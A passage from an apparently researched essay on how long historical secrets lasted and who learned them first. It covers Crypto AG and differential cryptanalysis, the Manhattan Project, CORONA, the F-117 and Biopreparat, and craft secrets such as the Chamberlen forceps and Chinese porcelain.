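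Outsiders found the attack at the end of the 1980s. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir could break a version of DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could also break versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key, though the real cipher has 16. Coppersmith points out that they were not quite the first to publish. Bert den Boer had used some of the same ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before most of Biham and Shamir's papers. IBM and the NSA therefore led by roughly 14 to 16 years.

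The missing reasons were a shallow secret, and many people suspected that IBM was hiding a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read messages. Coppersmith wanted to dispel that suspicion and had an interest in defending his own work, but independent evidence supports his account. According to a Wikipedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, the S-boxes resist the attack far better than random tables would. Diffie, Hellman and colleagues had also worked out several of the design rules from the published tables in 1976.

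The same article quotes an account in which the NSA helped to strengthen the S-boxes but tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, before they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so a 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find by brute force than a 56-bit key. If the account is accurate, the NSA protected the cipher against a clever attack while pushing for a key short enough that an organisation with enough computers could break it. In that case, the critics were wrong about the S-boxes but had some reason to distrust the agency.

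DES protected its users against an attack they had never heard of, so keeping the attack secret did not harm them in this respect. Makers of other ciphers did not know they needed such protection, which left their customers exposed to anyone who knew the method.

### Crypto AG

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments. From 12 June 1970, the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of it, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The CIA became the sole owner in 1994. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, the owners used the company to export both "strong" machines and "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with a realistic effort.

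American influence on the company began before the purchase. The National Security Archive (2020) describes a reported 1951 meeting between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American cryptographer William Friedman that laid the ground for a "gentlemen's understanding". Brustolin (2020) dates the start of negotiations to 1955 and an agreement to make readable machines to 1958. Counting from the purchase therefore gives a conservative estimate of how long the secret lasted.

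*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts the number of customer countries at more than sixty, though some counts are about twice as high. Only a few people knew who owned the company, and its ordinary employees were not among them.

The secret nevertheless leaked several times. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that it belonged to American and German intelligence and built weaknesses into its export machines on their orders. Army signals experts suggested examining a suspicious machine from abroad, but they did not get one until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user manual. They then began checking Switzerland's own machines, and the inquiry gradually stopped.

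A second inquiry followed the case of Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman whom Iran had imprisoned for nine months on suspicion of spying. The company dismissed him soon after he came home in 1993, and the press reported his story. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm. Only two could describe any manipulation of machines, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the firm's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein, but closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners.

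Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that other countries' intelligence services were behind the company, and it was collecting technical details so that it could read the weak machines' messages too. When the police asked, it told them it had no evidence of this. GPDel found that only the head of the service and one or two others knew at any given time, and that no defence minister learned of the operation until 2019.

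The oversight committee learned from a fact sheet in 2007 that American intelligence was behind a practice of building weaknesses into many manufacturers' machines for certain customers, but the fact sheet did not mention that a Swiss company was involved. This is an example of Pozen's problem of specification, because the committee knew of the practice but had no reason to ask about Crypto AG.

The intelligence services' own history finally exposed the operation. American officials compiled this account of nearly a hundred pages after 2000, and the German side obtained a copy around 2005. It later reached journalists at the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television, whose joint investigation DW reported on in February 2020. GPDel did not doubt that the document was authentic, although it found errors in the passages about Switzerland.

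The customer governments lost the privacy of their messages. They included the South American dictatorships behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign of repression. Brustolin notes that these dictatorships relied on the rigged machines to coordinate atrocities, which raises the question of what American and German officials read about those crimes and why they did not act. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland also benefited, particularly during a hostage affair in Libya.

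### The four cases compared

| Secret | What the holder hid | Who knew | Lead time | Concealment time | How it ended | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra and Colossus | The reading of enemy ciphers and the machines for it | About 10,000 staff, many of whom saw only fragments | About 2 years for Colossus over ENIAC | About 30 years | A former officer's book in 1974, official photographs in 1975 | Soviet intelligence gained; historians and the engineers lost |
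| Public-key cryptography | The idea and practical methods | Three inventors and an unknown number of colleagues | About 6 years for the idea, 3 for the RSA method | Nearly 28 years | Rediscovery in 1976–77, official release in 1997 | The public waited 3 to 6 years; the inventors lost credit |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The attack and the reasons for DES's design | At least ten designers, plus consultants and NSA staff | 14 to 16 years | About 20 years | Rediscovery by 1990, a designer's article in 1994 | DES users gained protection; users of other ciphers stayed exposed |
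| Crypto AG | The owners and the deliberate weaknesses | A few managers and officials in three countries | Does not apply to ownership | Nearly 50 years | An internal history that reached journalists in 2020 | Customer governments lost; Switzerland gained |

The idea of lead time fits the last case poorly. Another service could learn to read messages encrypted on the weak machines, as Switzerland's did, but the CIA's ownership of the company was not something anyone else could develop independently.

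### Why the secrets lasted

Small teams partly explain the secrecy, as the leak formula would predict, but Bletchley Park had thousands of staff. It protected its secrets by dividing the work among them and legally binding them to silence, even after the war. Employers could also choose and vet the people they told. According to SolarSPELL, the NSA gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance before he worked with the agency on the cipher.

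Codebreaking also needs little that outsiders can see. Ellis needed no test range or factory for his proof. Crypto AG had a factory, but it looked like an ordinary business selling cipher machines, and customers could inspect the building without learning who owned the company.

Codebreaking leads can stay secret probably mainly because reading a message does not change it. Dropping a new bomb reveals that it exists, but a government can read another's telegrams for decades without the sender noticing. It risks exposure when it acts on what it has learned. On television in April 1986, President Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing the contents of Libyan messages, which gave every government with similar cipher machines reason to worry about its own.

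Poor records also helped preserve secrecy. GPDel called it a stroke of luck that the Swiss service's files on Crypto AG had survived in a converted wartime bunker, because Swiss intelligence had destroyed many other records, some of them illegally. Historians might never learn of a similar operation whose files were destroyed, so the selection problem applies here too.

### When outsiders caught up

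Secrecy did not stop other people from having the same ideas. Outsiders took three to six years to match GCHQ's work and up to 16 to match IBM's. The difference may reflect how few academics studied ciphers in the 1970s. For 14 years nobody outside published anything close to differential cryptanalysis, and then several researchers reached it between 1988 and 1990. This is consistent with the chance of rediscovery in any given year starting low and rising as a field grows.

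Outsiders also found things that insiders had missed. Ellis conceded that GCHQ had not anticipated one of the early public methods, a scheme by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, though it turned out to be weak. The U.S. Department of Defense credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Ellis's history describes nothing equivalent. Coppersmith admitted that IBM's design rules only partly covered linear cryptanalysis, a stronger attack that Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. A secret lead in one technique is therefore weak evidence of a lead across the field. Leaked NSA papers on quantum computing showed no sign that the agency was ahead in that area.

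## Secret weapons, satellites and laboratories

Codebreakers can work in an ordinary office, but people who build bombs, satellites or aircraft need factories, launch sites and runways. They also have to hire thousands of workers without telling most of them what the work is for. Governments have still kept such programmes secret for years, although outsiders could often see that something was going on.

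### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed them, and far larger plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, made the uranium and plutonium. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used by the historian Wellerstein (2013) in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*. Turnover was high, with about a fifth of the Hanford construction crew leaving in an average month, so Wellerstein estimates that around half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or one American in 250.

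General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on compartmentalization, which meant telling workers only what their job required. Workers could discuss their work only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on an exception for his senior scientists. They met every week to discuss the whole problem because he thought they could not solve it otherwise.

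Elsewhere the rule worked well enough that many employees first learned from radio reports about Hiroshima what they had been making, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. So although half a million people worked on the bomb, many of them did not know the secret.

The project still leaked constantly. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

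These figures allow a rough comparison with Grimes's leak rates. If the project employed 125,000 people for the two years before Hiroshima, or 250,000 person-years, there was about one known leak for every 170 person-years. Grimes's low rate is one damaging leak per 244,000 person-years. Known leaks were therefore more than a thousand times as frequent as the damaging leaks in Grimes's low estimate, but almost none of them revealed to the public that the government was building an atomic bomb.

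The press helped to keep the Manhattan Project secret. The wartime Office of Censorship could not fine newspapers, but in June 1943 it asked editors not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing. In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) identifies a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* as the worst breach. John Raper, a columnist on holiday in New Mexico, wrote about a guarded "mystery city". He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer and mentioned reports of huge explosions. He also passed on local guesses that the scientists were developing chemical weapons, explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Groves prevented further coverage and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

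Germany and Japan don't seem to have made much use of the article. Wellerstein thinks the project was lucky, since an enemy could have worked out a good deal from what was already public.

### What Congress and Truman did not know

Officials at first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other things. By 1944 they needed more, and Congress authorised $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One of them seems to have told a journalist. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later recalled that he saw the two men talking and privately told the journalist that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist kept quiet.

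A few legislators noticed something odd. Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan who investigated military waste at his own expense, became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the army would not let him visit it. In June 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste and corruption in military spending asked about land purchases for the Hanford plant. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked Truman to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed.

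Truman became vice-president in January 1945 but still did not know the project existed when President Roosevelt died on 12 April, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*. This is another example of Pozen's problem of specification. The secret at Hanford was shallow, because Truman had known for almost two years that the army was hiding something there, but the bomb project was a deep secret.

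Stimson and Groves fully briefed Truman, the new president, on 25 April. Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that they brought a 23-page report and that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. He doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much new material in that time. He also thinks it is unclear whether Truman understood three months later that the air force would drop two bombs in quick succession.

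Secrecy therefore left the person responsible for the bomb little time to learn about it. It also gave ordinary Americans no say in a project that cost $2 billion. Atomic Archive describes this as an advantage for the project's managers, who could make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. The public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima attack.

The government had hidden the project for about three years, but it had hidden a working bomb for only three weeks, because the first test took place on 16 July.

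### What the Soviet Union knew

The Soviets knew about the atomic bomb long before Truman did. In 1941, within days of Britain's secret decision to begin research on the weapon, an informant in the British civil service told them about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium atoms split without an outside trigger, reached the same conclusion without a spy. In 1942, while serving as an army lieutenant, he looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear research had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a weapon and keeping their results secret. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb too, according to Scientific Russia.

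Physicists can keep their results from a rival by not publishing them, but an expert who knows what the journals should contain can notice that papers are missing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed this, but he could not learn from it how to build a bomb, how far the Americans had got or where they were working.

Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team, gave sketches of it to a Soviet courier. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944 and provided information that confirmed parts of what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on secrets. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) counts Oscar Seborer as a fourth spy.

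The project's security agents had worked hard to prevent this. One posed as a hotel clerk for more than two years. But they were looking for spies among half a million people, and the most important spies were scientists with legitimate work on the project.

In July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, not realising that Stalin already knew about it. Stalin calmly replied that he hoped the United States would make good use of it against Japan.

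On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb similar to the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). Until then, the United States had been the only country with a working bomb for about four years. The Soviets had stolen much of the design, so the lead would probably have lasted longer without the theft, though nobody knows how much longer.

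### CORONA and the National Reconnaissance Office

According to Richelson, a historian of intelligence, anyone who followed open hearings in Congress in the late 1950s and in 1960 could tell that the United States was developing a spy satellite to take photographs. In September 1961 the government created the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to run the work and made the whole effort covert.

Its first photographic satellites, called CORONA, operated from August 1960 to May 1972. They took more than 800,000 images.

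The NRO stayed out of the newspapers for twelve years. In 1973 a congressional report mentioned it by mistake, and the *Washington Post* published a long article about it. For some years afterwards, Pentagon press officers would confirm that the office existed if a reporter asked, but they later stopped. According to the National Security Archive, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence in the early 1970s, had opposed any official announcement because he feared a "slippery slope" from a harmless disclosure to a damaging one.

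President Carter acknowledged in 1978 that the United States photographed other countries from space. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office until 18 September 1992, 31 years after its creation. *Secret Spy-in-the-Sky Agency Disclosed* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) described it as already a "widely reported office". Images from the CORONA spy satellites stayed secret until February 1995, more than 34 years after the first successful mission.

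The delay kept useful photographs from the public. The presidential order that released them described them as scientifically or environmentally useful, presumably because they show how landscapes looked before other satellites photographed them. Secrecy also made it harder to hold the NRO to account, because Pentagon officials answered questions about it with "no comment".

### The F-117 stealth aircraft

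Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that reflect little of a radar beam back to its source. Lockheed flew a small demonstrator in December 1977, and the US Air Force decided a year later to develop a full-sized attack aircraft, the F-117. It first flew in June 1981 and was ready for operations in October 1983.

The Air Force hid the F-117 at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada. It spent more than $295 million there on a 12,000-foot runway, 54 individual hangars and elaborate security, according to All-Aero's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (2025). Crews served there on three-year tours and flew the aircraft only at night.

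The public knew a little about the technology throughout. In 1980 the Pentagon briefly admitted that it was testing stealth aircraft, and people speculated widely about what they looked like. The Pentagon announced the F-117 in November 1988, almost seven and a half years after its first flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Ends Long Silence on Stealth Fighter* (1988), the Pentagon disclosed that the Air Force had bought 52 of them and that three had crashed. The one photograph it released was murky, and All-Aero calls it deliberately misleading. The aircraft first appeared in public in April 1990.

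Taxpayers had paid for a fleet they could not discuss, and the secrecy also burdened the Air Force's own pilots. Until the announcement, a new pilot had to make even his first solo flight in the F-117 at night. It is unclear whether this contributed to any of the crashes.

The aircraft remained useful after the announcement. The Air Force first used it in combat in Panama in December 1989, and then with much greater effect in the Gulf War. An enemy who knew the aircraft existed still had to find it on radar, so the Air Force had more reason to keep the details of the design secret than to hide the aircraft's existence.

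### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk deaths

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids countries to develop or produce germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the programme had five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian work. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation, which employed several thousand scientists and technicians on weapons research. Some estimates put the entire programme's staff as high as 65,000.

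In April and May 1979, anthrax killed nearly 70 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. People do catch anthrax this way, and some Western scientists accepted the explanation.

American intelligence agencies suspected an accident. After British and West German newspapers reported the outbreak, analysts looked more closely at satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. This evidence suggested that something serious had happened, but could not prove what.

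In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to Sverdlovsk to interview doctors and relatives, visit cemeteries and examine tissue from autopsies. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, so the pattern pointed to anthrax spores that had escaped from the site and drifted downwind.

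The map showed where the spores came from but not why the laboratory had them. Less than a gram may have escaped, and that amount could have come from a large research experiment of a kind the treaty allows. Evidence of the programme's purpose came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and supplied more details.

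The Soviet government had hidden the programme's full size for nearly two decades. It had also misled the people of Sverdlovsk about a danger in their city, telling them to avoid bad meat, which could not help anyone who had already inhaled spores.

### The four programmes side by side

| Programme | People | Concealment time | What gave it away | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak, half a million in total | About 3 years for the project, 3 weeks for a working bomb | Official announcement after Hiroshima | No say in the cost or use of the bomb |
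| CORONA and the NRO | Unclear | 12 years until the press reported on the NRO, 31 until officials acknowledged it, 34 for the images | A slip in a congressional report, then official releases | Weaker oversight; scientists lacked useful images |
| F-117 | Unclear; 52 aircraft by 1988 | Over 7 years from the first flight | Official announcement after years of speculation | No debate about the fleet; added risk for pilots |
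| Biopreparat | Several thousand, perhaps 65,000 in the whole programme | Nearly 20 years | The 1979 deaths, then defectors | Nearly 70 deaths and a false explanation |

### Who found out first

Rivals often learned of these secrets before citizens did. Soviet intelligence knew about the atomic bomb project about four years before the American public did. Britain learned about Biopreparat from Pasechnik in 1989, but no newspaper named him until 1994. According to Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, many people outside the security services first heard then that the Soviet Union had run the world's largest germ-weapons programme.

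A rival government has more money and stronger motives than most citizens to look for such secrets. It also has good reason to keep quiet about what it finds, because disclosing it could expose its source. For example, the United States learned of Hall's espionage from decoded Soviet messages, but dropped the matter because it did not want to reveal in court that it could read them. A secret can therefore spread to several governments without becoming public.

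However, the Manhattan Project's security was aimed mainly at Germany and Japan, and neither infiltrated it. The Soviet Union had an advantage they lacked, because Fuchs and Hall were committed communists who volunteered to pass it information. Leaks to a rival may therefore depend less on how many people know a secret than on whether any of them sympathise with that rival.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak also fits poorly, because American analysts went back to their satellite images after Western newspapers drew attention to it. In the case of CORONA, Soviet officials could follow the same open hearings as American voters. The history of the F-117 offers no clear evidence either way.

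### What large programmes could hide

The size of these projects made their existence hard to conceal. The head of the school that had once occupied the Los Alamos site told the army that everyone in Santa Fe knew there was a scientific project there. Residents lost interest after a few months because nobody found out anything more. Biopreparat's institutes were real buildings with civilian names, so Soviet officials had to hide only what some of the staff did inside. The Pentagon acknowledged stealth aircraft eight years before it released a picture of the F-117, and Carter acknowledged spy satellites 17 years before the public saw CORONA's photographs.

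In each of these cases, a programme's purpose or performance was easier to hide than its existence. Outsiders could therefore guess the purpose but had trouble telling good guesses from bad ones. Raper described Los Alamos fairly accurately and reported a local belief that its scientists were developing explosives, which was close to the truth. But he also reported rumours of poison gas and a beam that stopped engines, and he could not tell which account was right.

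People can see one part of a programme without realising that it belongs to a larger one. Americans who lived near Oak Ridge or Hanford could see that the government was building something enormous, but the public was still astonished in August 1945 to learn of a single secret enterprise comparable in size to the American car industry.

The NRO is a clearer exception, since the government kept refusing to confirm that it existed long after acknowledging what its satellites did. Officials had set it up with a memorandum, and an office that exists mainly on paper is easier to hide than a factory or a runway. Newspapers reported nothing about it for its first twelve years.

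## Secrets of craftsmen, physicians and religious orders

Governments decided when to reveal the bomb, the satellites and the stealth aircraft, but the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon imagined inventors making such decisions. His unfinished story *New Atlantis*, published posthumously in 1627, describes a college called Salomon's House on a remote island. According to the preface, the college's purpose is to produce "great and marvellous works for the benefit of man".

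The college has 36 members, known as Fathers. Twelve of them travel abroad under false nationalities and bring home other countries' books and experiments, while the island hides its own existence. The Fathers meet to decide which of their inventions to publish, and they swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state but not others. On their rare visits to the island's cities, they announce whatever new inventions they "think good".

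A modern commentary, *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, says that the Fathers withhold what might harm mankind. Bacon's own text gives no rule for what they should withhold. He trusts their judgement, and nobody outside the college can overrule them.

### The Chamberlen forceps

Real inventors often kept their inventions secret simply to earn a living. William Chamberlen, a French Protestant surgeon, fled from Paris to England in 1569. The elder of his two sons named Peter probably invented the obstetric forceps around 1600.

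When a baby's head got stuck during birth, surgeons commonly pulled the child out with hooks fastened in its head. A few had used forceps long before the Chamberlens. Donaldson's *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps* (1912) mentions an eleventh-century pair with a rough inner surface, evidently meant for babies who had already died. The Chamberlens' version had smooth, hollowed blades that curved around the head. The operator slid in one blade at a time, locked the two together where they crossed, and pulled. Donaldson calls the instrument short and crude, and Bartlett's *The Mechanics of the Obstetrical Forceps* compares its handles to those of scissors.

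Any competent metalworker who saw the forceps could have copied them, so the Chamberlen family had to keep them hidden. According to a popular story, which may have been exaggerated over time, two people carried a huge box with gilded carvings into the house, everyone else left the room, and the Chamberlens blindfolded the mother. Doctors also had other reasons to hide the tool from a patient. In the nineteenth century, long after the secret was out, French obstetricians still advised wrapping the forceps in a cloth, locking the blades quietly and telling the woman that the doctor's hand would be enough. A British reviewer of Chailly's *A Practical Treatise on Midwifery* objected that she should know about the instrument and consent to its use.

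The Chamberlens hid the instrument but advertised that they had a secret. The younger Peter's son, also named Peter, wrote a petition to the House of Commons in which he lamented how many deaths ignorant midwives caused. He claimed that he and his sons could deliver women without injury to mother or child, and hinted that he would explain how for money.

His son Hugh tried to sell the secret in Paris in 1670. According to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*, Hugh tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, the leading obstetrician of the day. She was a very small woman with rickets, a disease that can deform the pelvis. Hugh failed and fatally ruptured her uterus. The episode shows that a secret technique is hard to sell, because Hugh could not show buyers the tool before they paid and so had to prove its worth on a patient.

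Hugh left France and translated Mauriceau's textbook into English in 1672. In the preface he criticised the use of hooks and told readers that his family had a better way, which he could not publish without damaging his father's and brothers' livelihood. Phillips reports that Hugh then built a large practice and made a great fortune.

The forceps became public in the 1730s, after the last Chamberlen to practise midwifery, Hugh's son, died in 1728. In 1733 Edmund Chapman, a country surgeon who had started delivering babies in about 1708, published what he could discover of the Chamberlens' method. Bartlett credits another practitioner, William Giffard, with the first forceps described and illustrated in print. It is unclear how much these men learned from leaks and how much they worked out for themselves.

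The family's own instruments turned up only in the early nineteenth century, when the occupant of Woodham Mortimer Hall, the third Peter's old house in Essex, found a trapdoor in a closet. It led to a second closet that held jewellery, letters, the petition to Parliament and two bags of instruments, according to a letter quoted in Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*.

Greene, in *Forceps Delivery*, estimated that the secret lasted half a century, while others say nearly two centuries. If the elder Peter had the forceps by 1600, the family concealed the design for about 133 years. But the evidence for such early use is thin, and the first reasonable sign of the instrument dates from about 1630. Counting from then, the secret lasted a little over a century.

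A small group could plausibly keep the design secret for that long. If five people knew it at any one time for a hundred years, the total would be 500 person-years, and even at the higher of Grimes's leak rates, the chance of exposure would be only about 12%.

### What the forceps secret cost

Phillips thinks that people will never forgive the Chamberlens for withholding knowledge that suffering women needed. Some mothers and babies probably died as a result, but nobody can say how many, because there are no records of how many births became obstructed in seventeenth-century England or how many of those the early forceps could have resolved.

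A rough calculation shows how uncertain the number of deaths caused by the secrecy is. England had about five million people for much of that century and perhaps 150,000 births a year. If forceps in general use had saved one life in every thousand births, a century of secrecy would have led to about 15,000 avoidable deaths, or 1,500 if they had saved one in every ten thousand. Both rates are invented, and the records don't show which is more accurate.

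Some evidence suggests that the true number was fairly low. Midwives attended nearly all births, and publishing the design would not have given them the skill to use it. The death in Paris shows that the instrument could do harm even in experienced hands. Publication also did not guarantee use. In 1858, 125 years after Chapman's book, the physician Tyler Smith complained that British doctors performed craniotomies, in which they broke open the skull to remove the child, twice as often as French doctors and four times as often as German ones. According to *Forceps Delivery during the Last Fifty Years*, his main remedy was to use forceps more.

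Secrecy also delayed improvements. The Chamberlens used much the same short instrument for generations. Within about twenty years of Chapman's book, other obstetricians had added a second curve to fit the mother's pelvis, which Donaldson says made the forceps much easier to use. If other obstetricians had known of the design earlier, doctors in England and elsewhere might have had better forceps decades sooner.

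### Greek fire, glass and porcelain

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s. In the tenth century, Emperor Constantine VII advised his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to say that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor. In 812 the Bulgarians captured some of the liquid and 36 of the tubes used to spray it, but there is no record that they used them. The historian Alex Roland has suggested that the Byzantines divided the knowledge so that an enemy who captured one person or machine could not learn the whole system, much as Groves did with the atomic bomb.

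The defenders of Constantinople seem to have lost Greek fire by the time crusaders took the city in 1204, and historians still do not know the exact recipe. Losing access to the right oil may have mattered as much as secrecy, but a group that limits a technique to very few people can lose it when those people die or scatter.

Venice was less successful at keeping its glassmaking secret. In 1291 the city ordered glassmakers to move their furnaces to the island of Murano, mainly to reduce the risk of fire, but the move also made the craftsmen easier to watch. Those who took their skills abroad risked punishment. Murano's makers developed an exceptionally clear glass in the mid-fifteenth century, and about a hundred years later emigrants were making similar glass in Antwerp and London. The Florentine priest Antonio Neri published many glassmaking recipes in 1612.

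China's lead in porcelain lasted far longer, roughly a thousand years. Its potters, whose trade came to centre on the city of Jingdezhen, made hard white porcelain by combining a white clay, kaolin, with a ground stone that melts into a kind of glass in a very hot kiln. Europeans bought the finished pieces but could not tell from them how they were made. In about 1708, the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger, whom the ruler of Saxony kept in custody, and the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus found a way to make it. The ruler opened a factory at Meissen two years later and tried to keep the method secret, but by 1719 a rival in Vienna was making porcelain with the help of workers from Meissen.

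China led Europe in making porcelain by about a thousand years, while Meissen led Vienna by about ten. Vienna could hire people who had already made porcelain, but a European buyer in 1500 had no practical way to recruit a potter from Jingdezhen and did not know which clay to look for. These obstacles are a more likely explanation for the difference than better secrecy in China.

### Religious orders

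In the better-documented cases, monks and priests spread techniques more often than they hid them, and several of those techniques were other people's secrets. They did this even though they had many of the things that help people keep secrets, such as obedience, private buildings and institutions that outlived their members. Less well-documented popular stories credit them with hidden machines, such as the "Chronovisor", a supposed device for viewing the past.

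Silk is the oldest example. The Chinese had raised silkworms for thousands of years, but the Roman writer Pliny still believed that silk came from the leaves of trees. According to the historian Procopius, monks who had lived in Asia told Emperor Justinian in about 552 that worms made it. He promised them a reward, and they returned with silkworm eggs. Justinian's government then tried to establish its own monopoly on silk production.

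François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit at Jingdezhen, also described how porcelain was made. His letters of 1712 and 1722 covered the materials, glazes and kilns, and drew on his own observations, Chinese books and converts who worked in the trade. Meissen already had its own method, so the letters did not end China's lead, but they helped later makers. One was the English chemist William Cookworthy, who looked for similar materials in Cornwall and patented his porcelain in 1768.

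Jesuits in South America sent Europe the bark of the cinchona tree, which contains quinine and treats malaria. They profited from the trade but did not hide what they were selling, and instructions printed in Rome in 1649 gave the dose. Robert Talbor, an English practitioner, cured rich patients with a remedy whose ingredients he kept secret. Louis XIV of France bought the recipe and, after Talbor's death, had it published. The remedy was mainly cinchona bark in wine.

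We know about the temple devices of Heron of Alexandria, an engineer of the first century AD, because he explained them in a book. In one device, a fire on an altar heats the air in a sealed vessel. The expanding air pushes water into a bucket, whose weight pulls the temple doors open. Another device releases a little holy water when a worshipper drops in a coin. A worshipper who did not know the mechanism might have taken the doors for a miracle, and some people see the devices as evidence of hidden priestly technology. There is no firm evidence that any temple installed the doors. Still, Heron's explanation makes his case much clearer than that of the "Baghdad battery", a clay jar that some people believe was an electric cell.

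Some orders did keep secrets. The Carthusian monks who make the liqueur Chartreuse still share its recipe with only a few members. Like the Chamberlens and the glassmakers of Murano, the monks had a product to sell. Commercial interest may therefore predict secrecy better than religious vows do, though the selection problem makes this uncertain.

### The furnace at Laskill

One claim of lost monastic technology has physical evidence behind it. The Cistercian monks of Rievaulx Abbey in Yorkshire owned ironworks at Laskill, about four miles away. Discover's *Henry's Big Mistake* reported that they had apparently built a prototype blast furnace there before Henry VIII closed the abbey in 1538. The archaeometallurgist Gerry McDonnell suggested that the industrial revolution might have begun there if the abbey had stayed open.

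The argument depends on slag, the waste left after smelting. In a bloomery, the traditional type of furnace, the iron forms a pasty lump without fully melting, and much of the iron in the ore ends up in the slag. A blast furnace is hotter and produces liquid iron, so its slag contains much less iron. Low-iron slag at Laskill would suggest an unusually advanced furnace.

McDonnell published the evidence with two colleagues in *Early Iron-Working Case Studies* (Vernon, McDonnell and Schmidt, 1998). They surveyed Timberholme, the likely site of the Laskill works, and detected a square structure about ten metres across, next to a channel that could have supplied a waterwheel to drive the bellows. They also analysed three pieces of slag. One resembled ordinary bloomery slag, another was rich in iron oxide, and the third closely resembled slag from the blast furnace that later operated at Rievaulx.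 They proposed that Timberholme was a "high bloomery", a furnace that could work as either a bloomery or a blast furnace, but put a question mark after the label.

So the chemical case for a blast furnace rests mainly on one piece of slag, and a small sample can suggest a more advanced furnace than the one that produced it. *The possible water-powered bloomery at Goscote* (Dungworth, 2010) reports that black bloomery slag from that site in the English Midlands contained roughly 36–44% iron oxide, but some pieces had glassy patches with less than 6%. Two of these patches were close in composition to early blast-furnace slag.

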